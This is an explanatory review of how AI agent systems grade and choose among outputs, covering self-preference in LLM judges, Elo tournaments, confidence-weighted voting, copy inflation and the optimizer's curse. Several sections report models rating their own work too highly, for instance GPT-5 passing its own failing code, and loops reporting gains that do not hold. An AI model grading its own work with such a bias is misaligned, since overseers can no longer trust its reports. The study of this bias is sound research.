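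Experts and models may also agree because the same features influence both. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing proposals from similarly rated systems preferred the longer one in 53% to 59% of cases, depending on the criterion. They may have preferred longer proposals partly for their useful detail, since their ratings of overall quality closely followed how specific a proposal was.

Developers can also tune a judge until it agrees with an expert. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for experimental plans with a human expert's, and revised the rubric and prompt until agreement passed a set threshold on all six parts of the rubric. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but the resulting agreement partly measures how well the prompt fits one person's scoring. New plans and a different expert would be a stronger test. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026)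 checks a judge's novelty scores against a more independent reference, comments from real peer reviewers that the judge has not seen.

### Preference for its own text

A subagent that grades its own findings may favor them because it wrote them, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. But a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a reference score, used as an estimate of the answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer.

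A judge may prefer its own worse answer because it can't tell which answer is better, not because it is biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship doesn't explain its choice. They repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control and estimate that uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for about 90% of the self-preference on average.

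The remaining preference varied with model size. On one set of general instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was a better judge than the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, but self-preference made up a larger share of its remaining error. The smallest model gave its own inferior answers a 50% chance of being better, and gave other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance. The larger model gave its own inferior answers only a 22% chance, which was 12 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

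Newer models still clearly prefer their own answers when different models judge the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and the average ranks are calculated from the study's win rates and rank differences.

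| Model | Average place from other judges | Average place from itself | Places gained | Own score minus others' scores (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
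| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But the size of this gain is not a fair way to compare how biased the models are. Claude Opus 5 gained only about one place, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it had almost no room to gain more.

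Scores and ranks sometimes showed opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, so it must have marked down its competitors' answers even more. An orchestrator that compared Terra's scores for its own work with a more generous model's scores would underrate Terra's work, even though Terra was one of the judges most biased toward their own answers.

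When the judges could see the models' names, their preference for their own answers weakened slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. They therefore didn't need the names to favor their own answers, and may have preferred answers that matched their idea of a good one. The experiment shows that models rate their own work differently from outside judges, but not whose ranking is closer to the truth, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

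Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made one-sentence story elements. The models then graded one another's selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded the two models that barely varied their ratings. Familiar wording therefore probably explains more of the preference than familiar choices do, although choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions.

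In a second experiment, a label alone changed the grades. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to selections labeled "your own selection" and about 4.5 to those labeled as another model's. All ten models showed this gap, and it was nearly the same whether the label was true or false. Ansari and colleagues found a small opposite effect, but this does not necessarily contradict the result, because their labels were product names, which a model may not connect with itself. A prompt that tells a subagent to "rate your findings" contains the same kind of label, which is easy to leave out.

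### What rubrics and comparisons improve

A rubric of fixed yes-or-no criteria leaves a judge less discretion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested rubrics whose criteria a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. On the writing instructions, judges showed significantly less self-preference when using a rubric than when choosing between two outputs, but about as much as when giving one overall grade.

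Some models showed strong self-preference even with objective criteria. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if the code was its own as it was if the code came from an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. A bias toward its own code could explain the difference, but so could a repeated misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging it, and more detailed criteria would not correct that.

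GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did on the subjective criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical chat. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than those about accuracy. In the instruction test, a majority vote among five models from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges.

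A judge can find it easier to say which of two findings is more important than to decide whether one deserves a 7 or an 8, and comparisons from strict and generous judges can be combined. The drawback is that Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference in such comparisons. This bias matters most when a subagent compares its own finding with another model's, and much less when one model wrote both.

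A judge's top choice can be stable even when its full ranking is not. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, judges chose the same best answer 87% of the time and ordered any two answers the same way 92% of the time, but reproduced the full ranking of eight only 16% of the time. Their self-preference also hardly changed, at 1.26 places. Repeating a grading step reduces random variation but does not correct errors that the judge makes every time.

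A model's ability to do a task may be the best predictor of how accurately it judges work on that task. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that better generators were better evaluators on tasks with checkable answers, and recommends testing a model on a task before using it as a judge. If this carries over to research, self-grades will be least reliable on the questions a subagent finds hardest. In an early example from chemistry, included in the survey by Ding and colleagues, the ChemCrow agent's developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when judging its own work.

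### Tournaments of hypotheses

Automated science systems have to choose among ideas before anyone has tested them. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI released in 2024, comes up with ideas, tests them in computer experiments and writes papers on the results. Its model rates each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It does this before the experiments, so the ratings reflect only the model's opinion of a proposal it has just written.

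Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, uses a tournament instead. Some of its agents generate and criticize hypotheses, a ranking agent compares them through simulated scientific debates, and another agent refines them. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. In the usual form, given in *SciArena* (2025), the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is:

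Expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

After each match, the rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

New rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how much each match can change a rating. If A has 1,600 points and B has 1,400, A should win 76% of the time. With K set to 32, A gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing. Ratings updated this way depend partly on match order. They also have no fixed meaning outside the tournament, since one hypothesis finishes first even if all of them are false.

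Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's highest ratings kept rising as the system ran longer. Gottweis and colleagues caution that these ratings are the system's own evaluation, not independent ground truth. The system also uses feedback from the tournament to improve its hypotheses, so some of the rise could come from learning what the ranking agent rates highly.

Experts then compared Co-Scientist's proposals with those of three other models on 11 biomedical goals. They gave Co-Scientist the best average rank, 2.36 out of 4, but its lead was small, since the average would be 2.5 if they had no preference. They rated its proposals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The experts' preferences seemed to match the Elo ratings, but this was a comparison of four systems. A scientist using Co-Scientist needs to know whether the ratings distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones in the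 same run, which is a harder test.

Experts picked five of 30 top-ranked proposals to reuse existing drugs against acute myeloid leukemia, and three of the five drugs inhibited leukemia cells in laboratory tests. They also picked three proposals that had no earlier preclinical evidence, and one of these drugs, KIRA6, inhibited several types of leukemia cell. Four successes in eight is encouraging for drug discovery, but the tests cannot show whether a higher rating meant a better chance of success, because all the candidates were highly ranked and experts made the final choice.

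### When researchers carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues came closer to testing whether grades for ideas predict results. Their first study (2024) involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). An LLM agent generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records in each round. Experts who didn't know where each idea came from judged the agent's ideas more novel than those of human experts.

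In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study, 24 from the agent and 19 from humans. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher.

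The second set of scores was still expert opinion, and 43 projects in one field are a small sample. But the reviewers could see whether the ideas had worked, and their judgment changed. This is a problem for every study that validates an LLM judge against experts' ratings of untested ideas, because a judge that perfectly reproduced the first reviewers' scores would also have overrated the agent's ideas.

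### A high grade despite stated doubts

Some systems make an agent list its doubts before it grades its own answer, which should reduce overconfidence. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) tried this on a problem with a known solution. Docking software proposes many poses, or positions that a drug molecule might take in a protein. GPT-5 was asked to pick the pose closest to the one in the protein's crystal structure, using measurements such as how deeply the molecule was buried. It then reported its confidence level and the uncertainties behind it.

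GPT-5 picked the right pose for five of ten proteins. It was right in two of the four cases it rated high confidence (50%), neither of the two it rated medium-high, and three of the four it rated medium (75%). One more correct high-confidence pick would have closed the gap between high and medium, and the six picks below high confidence were also 50% correct overall. Khiari and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the confidence levels are uncalibrated. The ten cases show that high confidence can accompany a serious error, but they are too few to show how often it does.

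In a case involving the enzyme carbonic anhydrase 2, GPT-5 chose the wrong pose with high confidence and did not rank the correct one in its top seven. It wrote that the strain values in its data were probably artifacts, and that water molecules and the placement of hydrogen atoms could affect the ranking, but predicted they would reorder only close runners-up. It still reported high confidence because its chosen pose was better than the correct one on most of the measurements, including burial depth and clashes with the protein.

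GPT-5's explanations were faithful to the data it had. Khiari and colleagues compared GPT-5's stated weight for each measurement with how much the chosen pose stood out on that measurement. The median correlation was 0.80 for right answers and 0.87 for wrong ones, so a coherent justification was no sign of a correct choice. In the five failures, the correct pose was about average on the measurements GPT-5 weighted most, and neither GPT-5's grade nor its list of doubts could supply the missing evidence.

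## Does weighting answers by confidence lead to better answers?

Badly calibrated self-ratings can still help a system choose between different answers from several rollouts, because the right answer only needs to be rated higher than the others. On hard search questions it often is, and choosing by stated confidence usually works better than choosing the most common answer. The advantage is smaller on easier questions and almost disappears on long reports. Confidence computed from token probabilities helps search agents less reliably, because the text they retrieve distorts it.

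### Four ways to choose an answer

Most voting methods use one rule. Each rollout adds its weight to the answer it gave, and the answer with the largest total wins:

Total for an answer = sum of the weights of all rollouts that gave it

A simple majority vote gives every rollout a weight of 1, while a confidence-weighted vote weights each rollout by its confidence. A system can also skip the vote and take the answer with the highest confidence, or run one rollout at a time and stop when an answer's confidence reaches a threshold.

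Suppose an orchestrator asks when a new chip plant will open and seven rollouts answer in this order:

| Rollout | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2028 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2030 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2027 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2029 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 2028 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 2027 | 0.40 |

A simple majority vote gives 2027, which has three votes. Weighting the votes by confidence gives 2028, whose two votes total 1.45, compared with 1.05 for 2027. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence gives 2029. Retrying with a confidence threshold of 0.80 gives 2030, without running the last four rollouts.

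Picking the answer with the highest confidence depends only on the order of the ratings, but a weighted vote also depends on how far apart they are. If all seven ratings were between 0.90 and 0.95, 2027 would win the weighted vote too, because three votes of 0.90 outweigh two of 0.95. When agents rate everything highly, a weighted vote therefore works like an unweighted one.

Both methods also need ratings that differ between answers to the same question, which a high AUROC across many questions doesn't guarantee. Retrying can also use differences between questions, by making more attempts at the ones that are difficult for the agent.

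### What stated confidence adds

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked two open models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate their confidence in each BrowseComp answer. The ratings were far too high. Of the answers rated 90% to 94%, neither model got more than 53% right. But answers rated below 70% were almost never right, and those rated above 95% were right more than twice as often as answers overall.

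BrowseConf uses this pattern to decide when to try again. It sets a confidence threshold using a separate set of questions, picking the lowest threshold above which answers are more accurate than average by a chosen margin. The agent then attempts each new question up to ten times, stopping once an answer reaches the threshold. If none does, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

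The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets for retrying.

| | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Simple majority of ten | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of ten | 52.2% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 59.9% |
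| Retrying from scratch | 52.1% (3.76) | 51.6% (2.32) | 41.3% (5.67) | 59.2% (3.43) |
| At least one of ten right | 70.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

On the English questions, gpt-oss-120b reached 52.1% accuracy with retrying, using 3.76 attempts on average, compared with 47.5% for a majority vote over ten attempts. The weighted vote was as accurate as retrying, so the main benefit of retrying here was that it needed fewer attempts. But the retries have to run one after another, so a hard question may take longer than it would with ten attempts run in parallel.

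Telling the agent its earlier low-confidence answers and asking for a different one raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the English questions to 54.5%, but lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on the Chinese questions to 54.3%, well below that of a simple majority vote. This instruction can rule out a correct answer that the agent doubted.

In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), Lee, Yen and colleagues compared the voting methods on three newer open models, with eight rollouts per question. Using confidence improved the choice among short answers, as it had in the original 2025 BrowseComp study. They also tested the models on ResearchRubrics, which scores long research reports against detailed criteria.

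| | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, one rollout | 27.4% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| BrowseComp, simple majority | 32.7% | 47.3% | 60.7% |
| BrowseComp, confidence-weighted vote | 50.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| BrowseComp, highest confidence | 51.3% | 58.7% | 70.7% |
| ResearchRubrics score, one rollout | 37.5 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| ResearchRubrics score, highest confidence | 37.7 | 42.4 | 39.0 |

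On BrowseComp, the weighted vote beat a simple majority by 6 to 18 points. It did about as well as choosing the answer with the highest confidence, and with only 150 questions, the differences between those two methods could be due to chance.

Voting doesn't work for choosing among long reports, because no two are the same. Choosing the report with the highest confidence instead changed the average score by only −1.0 to +1.9 points, which Lee and colleagues attribute to poor calibration on such tasks. An orchestrator could still use voting for a single fact within a report, such as the year a plant will open.

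Confidence can help most when few attempts reach the right answer, because a majority vote will then usually miss it. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on hard search questions, where a single attempt succeeded 9.3% of the time. With 16 attempts, at least one was right on 38.3% of questions. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence was right on 24.6%, better than either kind of vote. *AgentFugue* (2026), a system in which several agents work on the same task, also chooses the team's answer by highest confidence by default.

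The gain was much smaller in tests with easier questions. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) tested two agents on three sets of long search tasks, where a single rollout was right 59.7% of the time on average. With 16 rollouts, a simple majority vote was right 75.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 76.7%. In two of the six combinations of agent and test, the weighting made no difference.

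### Token probabilities without search

Token-probability confidence requires no extra question to the model. One of the best-known methods is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* for problems that a model solves by reasoning alone. At each step, it looks at the k most likely next tokens (20 in their experiments) and computes:

Token confidence = −(1 ÷ k) × sum of the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens

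This number is high when the model gives one token most of the probability, because the logarithms of the other tokens' tiny probabilities are very negative. DeepConf averages it over stretches of one or two thousand tokens. It can rate an attempt by its least confident stretches, where the reasoning may have gone wrong, or by its final stretch, which contains the conclusion.

Fu and colleagues used 512 attempts per problem, mostly on competition mathematics. Weighting the votes by average confidence changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points in any of 14 combinations of model and test. The large gains came from discarding the less confident attempts before the vote. When only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings were counted, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 69.6% to 83.9% on problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b improved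 from 97.0% to 99.9%.

Discarding so many attempts can also lower accuracy. On the HMMT problems, the same filter reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model being confident in wrong answers, and suggest keeping the most confident 90% of attempts as a safer setting.

### How retrieved text inflates token probabilities

*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "copy inflation" for a problem that arises when DeepConf rates search agents. A search agent adds every page it reads to its context. If it later copies a name or number from one of those pages, the model gives that word a high probability because the word is already in the context, even if it doesn't answer the question.

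An agent that has read about the wrong chip plant can write that plant's opening date with the same token-probability confidence as an agent that has read about the right one. Since most of what every rollout writes also appears in the pages it retrieved, the rollouts get similar scores. Their votes then have nearly equal weights, so the weighted vote works almost like a simple majority vote.

Kook and colleagues measured this mainly with Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search model. They ran it on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Tokens that appeared in the retrieved text had a mean log probability 0.50 higher than other tokens, so their typical probability was about 1.65 times as high. In the median rollout, 93% of content tokens appeared in the retrieved text.

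They then split the variation in DeepConf scores into differences between questions and differences between rollouts on the same question. Only differences between rollouts can affect a vote, and their share of the total variation fell from 0.39 on the questions with the least copying to 0.20 on those with the most. Questions that all eight rollouts got wrong still had an average score that was 87% of the peak.

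The 93% figure overstates literal copying because the test counts a token as copied if it occurs anywhere in the retrieved text, including many ordinary words the agent would have written anyway. But common words do not explain the gap in log probability, which was slightly larger without common function words (0.54) and larger still among tokens of at least eight characters (0.62).

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across several models and tests, the gap was always positive but ranged from 0.04 to 0.69. For Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, it was 0.11 in that comparison but 0.50 in the main analysis.

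### Testing whether copying is the cause

Two experiments tested whether copying causes the problem. In the first, the researchers recalculated DeepConf scores without the copied tokens for ten combinations of model and test. If copying makes scores similar, the recalculated scores should be more spread out, and they were in eight of the ten combinations.

The wider spread did not help in choosing answers. The new scores separated right rollouts from wrong ones less well in nine of the ten combinations, and voting accuracy improved in only two. For gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus, AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.43, below chance. The copied tokens include the names and numbers that distinguish one answer from another, so ignoring them removes useful information along with the inflation.

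In the second experiment, the researchers computed the probabilities of the answer tokens in 100 finished rollouts twice, once with the retrieved documents in the context and once with each document replaced by a placeholder. Without the documents, the log probability of copied tokens fell by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.11 for other tokens. The drop was larger for copied tokens in 82 of the 100 rollouts. This is direct evidence that the documents raise the probability of the words they contain. The first experiment links those words to the similar scores.

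### Weighting by overlap with retrieved text

Kook and colleagues propose ignoring the model's probabilities and comparing its answer with the pages it retrieved. In their method, Retrieval-Grounded Voting, each rollout has this weight:

Weight = largest value, over all retrieved documents, of (distinct answer words found in the document ÷ distinct words in the answer)

The "answer" here is the final text with its explanation, without the agent's earlier reasoning. The count leaves out common function words. If an answer has 40 distinct words and the best-matching document contains ten of them, the weight is 0.25. A long document doesn't lower the weight, because the divisor is the length of the answer.

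One question was to identify a film from several clues. One rollout gave the right answer, *Last Christmas*, and three gave *Crazy Rich Asians*. The DeepConf scores were nearly the same, at 7.53 for the right answer and 7.54 to 7.96 for the wrong ones, so the three wrong votes won easily when weighted by DeepConf. The overlap score was 0.115 for the right answer and no more than 0.028 for any of the others, so with that weighting the right vote outweighed the three wrong ones combined.

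Over all 830 questions, Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy was 62.0% with a simple majority vote, 65.7% with DeepConf and 71.1% with the overlap score. At least one of the eight rollouts was right on 74.2% of questions, so no method of choosing among them could have done much better than the overlap score. Nearly all of its gain over DeepConf came from the 122 questions on which only one or two rollouts were right. On those questions, accuracy was 84.4% with the overlap score and 49.2% with DeepConf.

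The overlap score did at least as well as DeepConf and a simple majority in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests. Its advantage over DeepConf ranged from zero to 5.4 points. Many of the combinations had 150 questions or fewer, where one point is only one or two questions, so the consistency across combinations is more convincing than any single gain.

A high overlap score doesn't show that an agent based its answer on its own sources. When each answer was paired with documents from another rollout on the same question, the average score gap between right and wrong answers stayed at 0.080. With documents from a different question, it fell to 0.025. The score therefore seems to depend on whether the answer contains details from pages relevant to the question. Rollouts with right answers found 94% of the documents that the benchmark lists as supporting the answer, compared with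 31% for rollouts with wrong answers.

The method can also favor a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary. It picked a wrong answer on 26 of the 616 questions where at least one rollout was right. In 24 of those cases, the winning rollout had read pages on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. In one, a question about a cricket match, a wrong answer from the 2019 World Cup had an overlap score of 0.235, while the correct answer, from the 2013 Indian Premier League, scored 0.141. Similarly, a report that a plant "will open in 2027" would overlap almost completely with a press release in which the company says only that it hopes to open the plant then.

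The method needs a reasonably long answer. When Kook and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to reply with only a name, its accuracy with the overlap score was 53.3%, the same as with DeepConf. They also warn that the method relies on whatever the agent retrieves, so planted false pages could raise the scores of rollouts that copy from them.

### Stated confidence fails differently

Copy inflation raises token probabilities but doesn't directly raise a stated rating, which the model writes as a separate number. For example, a model can copy an opening date with a token probability close to 1 and then state only 40% confidence in it. However, Xuan and colleagues found that using a search tool can make a model state higher confidence in its wrong answers.

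Kook and colleagues also weighted votes by stated confidence in the same 20 combinations. This beat a simple majority vote in twelve, tied in two and did worse in six. On BrowseComp, it improved accuracy for all five models, by 1.3 to 7.6 points. On FRAMES, an easier test that combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, it helped only one model and lowered another's accuracy by four points. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which confidence helped most on hard questions.

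The two kinds of confidence also differ in how safely a system can rely on the single highest-scoring answer. In a test with eight rollouts, a single rollout was right 59.2% of the time. Taking the answer with the highest DeepConf score raised accuracy to only 60.7%, while using the same scores as voting weights raised it to 70.0%. With stated confidence, taking the highest-rated answer often did as well as a weighted vote or better.

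Stated confidence and overlap may contain different information. Using both beat using overlap alone in nine of the 20 combinations, by up to 3.8 points. But the researchers set the relative weight of the two measures separately for each combination, to maximize accuracy on the questions they were testing, so the gains will probably be smaller on new questions.

### Checking each answer with new searches

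A rollout's own confidence can only reflect the evidence in that rollout. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate verifier that searches for more evidence. The verifier uses the same model and tools as the search agent but is prompted to check a proposed answer. It looks for evidence on each condition in the question and gives the answer a confidence score, which the system can use to weight votes or pick the top answer.

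This works well when checking is easier than searching. One BrowseComp question asks for a 1992 video game. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, and the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but anyone with a candidate title can check each clue directly. On BrowseComp, the GLM-4.5 model used about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

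Extra tool calls for checking also improved accuracy more than extra calls for searching. GLM-4.5 started at 35.7% accuracy. About 560 extra calls for new rollouts raised this to 40.8% with a simple majority vote, while about 100 calls by the verifier raised it to 45% with a weighted vote. The test used only 100 questions, but two other models showed a similar pattern. Checking each answer several times and averaging the scores also helped, raising the K2 model's accuracy on the Chinese version from 31% to 36%.

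The advantage depends on the task. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, K2 needed almost as many calls to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2). Open research questions, which come with no list of clues, may be even harder to check, and a verifier that runs on the same model may find and rely on the same misleading page.

A system can also compare the evidence its rollouts have already collected, without new searches. Lee and colleagues gave an aggregator agent tools to read the final answers, search the record of each rollout and open the relevant parts before writing a new answer. On BrowseComp, the aggregator was 0.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the best confidence-based method. On ResearchRubrics, it scored 45.3, 49.4 and 45.4 for the three models, 6 to 8 points more than taking the report with the highest confidence. The aggregator added 5.7% to the cost of the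 eight rollouts.

These results depend on how capable the aggregator is. Lee and colleagues used the same model for the rollouts and the aggregator. When Zhou and colleagues tested this method with Qwen3-32B as the aggregator, it averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a simple majority vote. Their own alternative, TRACE, is a small network trained to choose among the existing answers. It connects rollouts that opened the same document, so that evidence from one can affect another's score. TRACE reached 78.6%, but only 72.7% without these connections. Unlike a confidence vote, it needs training examples with known correct answers.

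### Pooling confidence after a debate

When agents discuss a question before answering, their confidence ratings are no longer independent evidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies how to combine the ratings of two debating agents. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other's reasoning and may revise its answer. In the paper's main method, the system accepts a revision only if the agent's confidence rises by more than a set amount.

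The system then combines the two confidence levels, c₁ and c₂. They first recalibrate each model's ratings, a sensible step because the more confident of two models can be the worse choice. If the agents agree and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is:

Combined confidence = c₁c₂ ÷ (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents give the same answer with confidence ratings of 0.80 and 0.70, the system assigns that answer a confidence of 0.90. If they disagree, it keeps the more confident agent's answer but lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.63.

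The formula is simpler in log-odds, log(c ÷ (1 − c)). The system adds the two agents' log-odds if they agree and takes the difference if they disagree. But agents that have read each other's arguments partly repeat the same evidence, so adding their log-odds counts some of it twice. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the result by a discount, which they fitted on questions with known answers.

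The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, it reduces the two agreeing agents' combined confidence from 0.90 to 0.81, barely higher than the more confident agent's rating of 0.80. For the main method, the discount lowered ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It left the ranking of answers almost unchanged because it scales all the log-odds by the same factor.

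Pooled ratings also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ratings from a single agent or an ordinary debate did. Pooling had much less effect on the answers themselves. On yes-or-no questions and two tests of identifying an author's stance, the main method's accuracy score stayed within a point of the better single agent's. On college-level questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, pooling raised the score by 1.9 to 3.4 points, but an ordinary debate raised it by 4.4. The agents were open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that chose among fixed labels, so the right discount could be quite different for larger agents that search the web.

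## What goes wrong when only the highest-rated results are kept?

An orchestrator that receives ten findings and has room for one will usually take the one with the highest rating. A high rating can come from good work or from an error that inflates the rating, and picking the highest selects for both. The chosen finding is therefore worse, on average, than its rating suggests, even if the ten ratings are right on average. The problem gets worse when agents make the same mistakes, or when they have information that a high rating will get their findings selected.

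### Why the best-rated finding disappoints

Suppose that each finding has a true quality, and that its rating is this quality plus a random error:

Rating = true quality + error

If each rating is the sum of quality and error, and these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the best-rated of ten findings has an expected rating of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

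Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given rating. The top-rated finding has an expected quality of about 1.09, which is half its expected rating, and the rest is error. Choosing by rating still helps, because a finding picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. If the ratings had no error, the top-rated finding would have an expected quality of 1.54.

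In general, let s be the standard deviation of true quality, e that of the error, and m the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Then:

Expected rating of the winner = m × √(s² + e²)

Expected true quality of the winner = m × s² ÷ √(s² + e²)

Expected overstatement = m × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

The table gives the winner's expected rating and true quality when s is 1.

| Findings compared | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
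|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 rated, 0.76 true | 1.20 rated, 0.60 true | 1.89 rated, 0.38 true |
| 10 | 1.72 rated, 1.38 true | 2.18 rated, 1.09 true | 3.44 rated, 0.69 true |
| 100 | 2.80 rated, 2.24 true | 3.55 rated, 1.77 true | 5.61 rated, 1.12 true |

Comparing more findings improves the quality of the top-rated one but also widens the gap between its rating and its quality. Reducing the rating error helps more here than adding candidates. The top-rated of ten findings with an error of 0.5 is better than the top-rated of a hundred with an error of 2, although its rating is less than a third as high.

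Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are more spread out. By the formula, if rating errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of ten options is overrated by an average of 1.54 when all ten are equally good, but by only 0.69 when their true quality has a standard deviation of 2.

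An error shared equally by all the findings does not change their order. If one model rates all ten findings 1 point too high, the orchestrator still picks the same winner. The winner's expected rating rises to 3.18, but its expected quality stays at 1.09. Comparing the findings with one another cannot reveal this error. The error does no harm when the orchestrator keeps the top three findings, but an orchestrator that keeps everything above a fixed score will accept too many.

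### The selection effect in practice

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system tested them on a small set of questions. The system adopted the best new version if it scored higher than the current one. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 questions that were not used in the selection.

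In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5 models, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a separate analysis of 16-question sets, the winner's real advantage over the other candidates was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task.

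A system can report steady progress while making none. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks. Actual accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, reported a gain of 18.8 points on one of these tasks, but the actual gain was 1.2.

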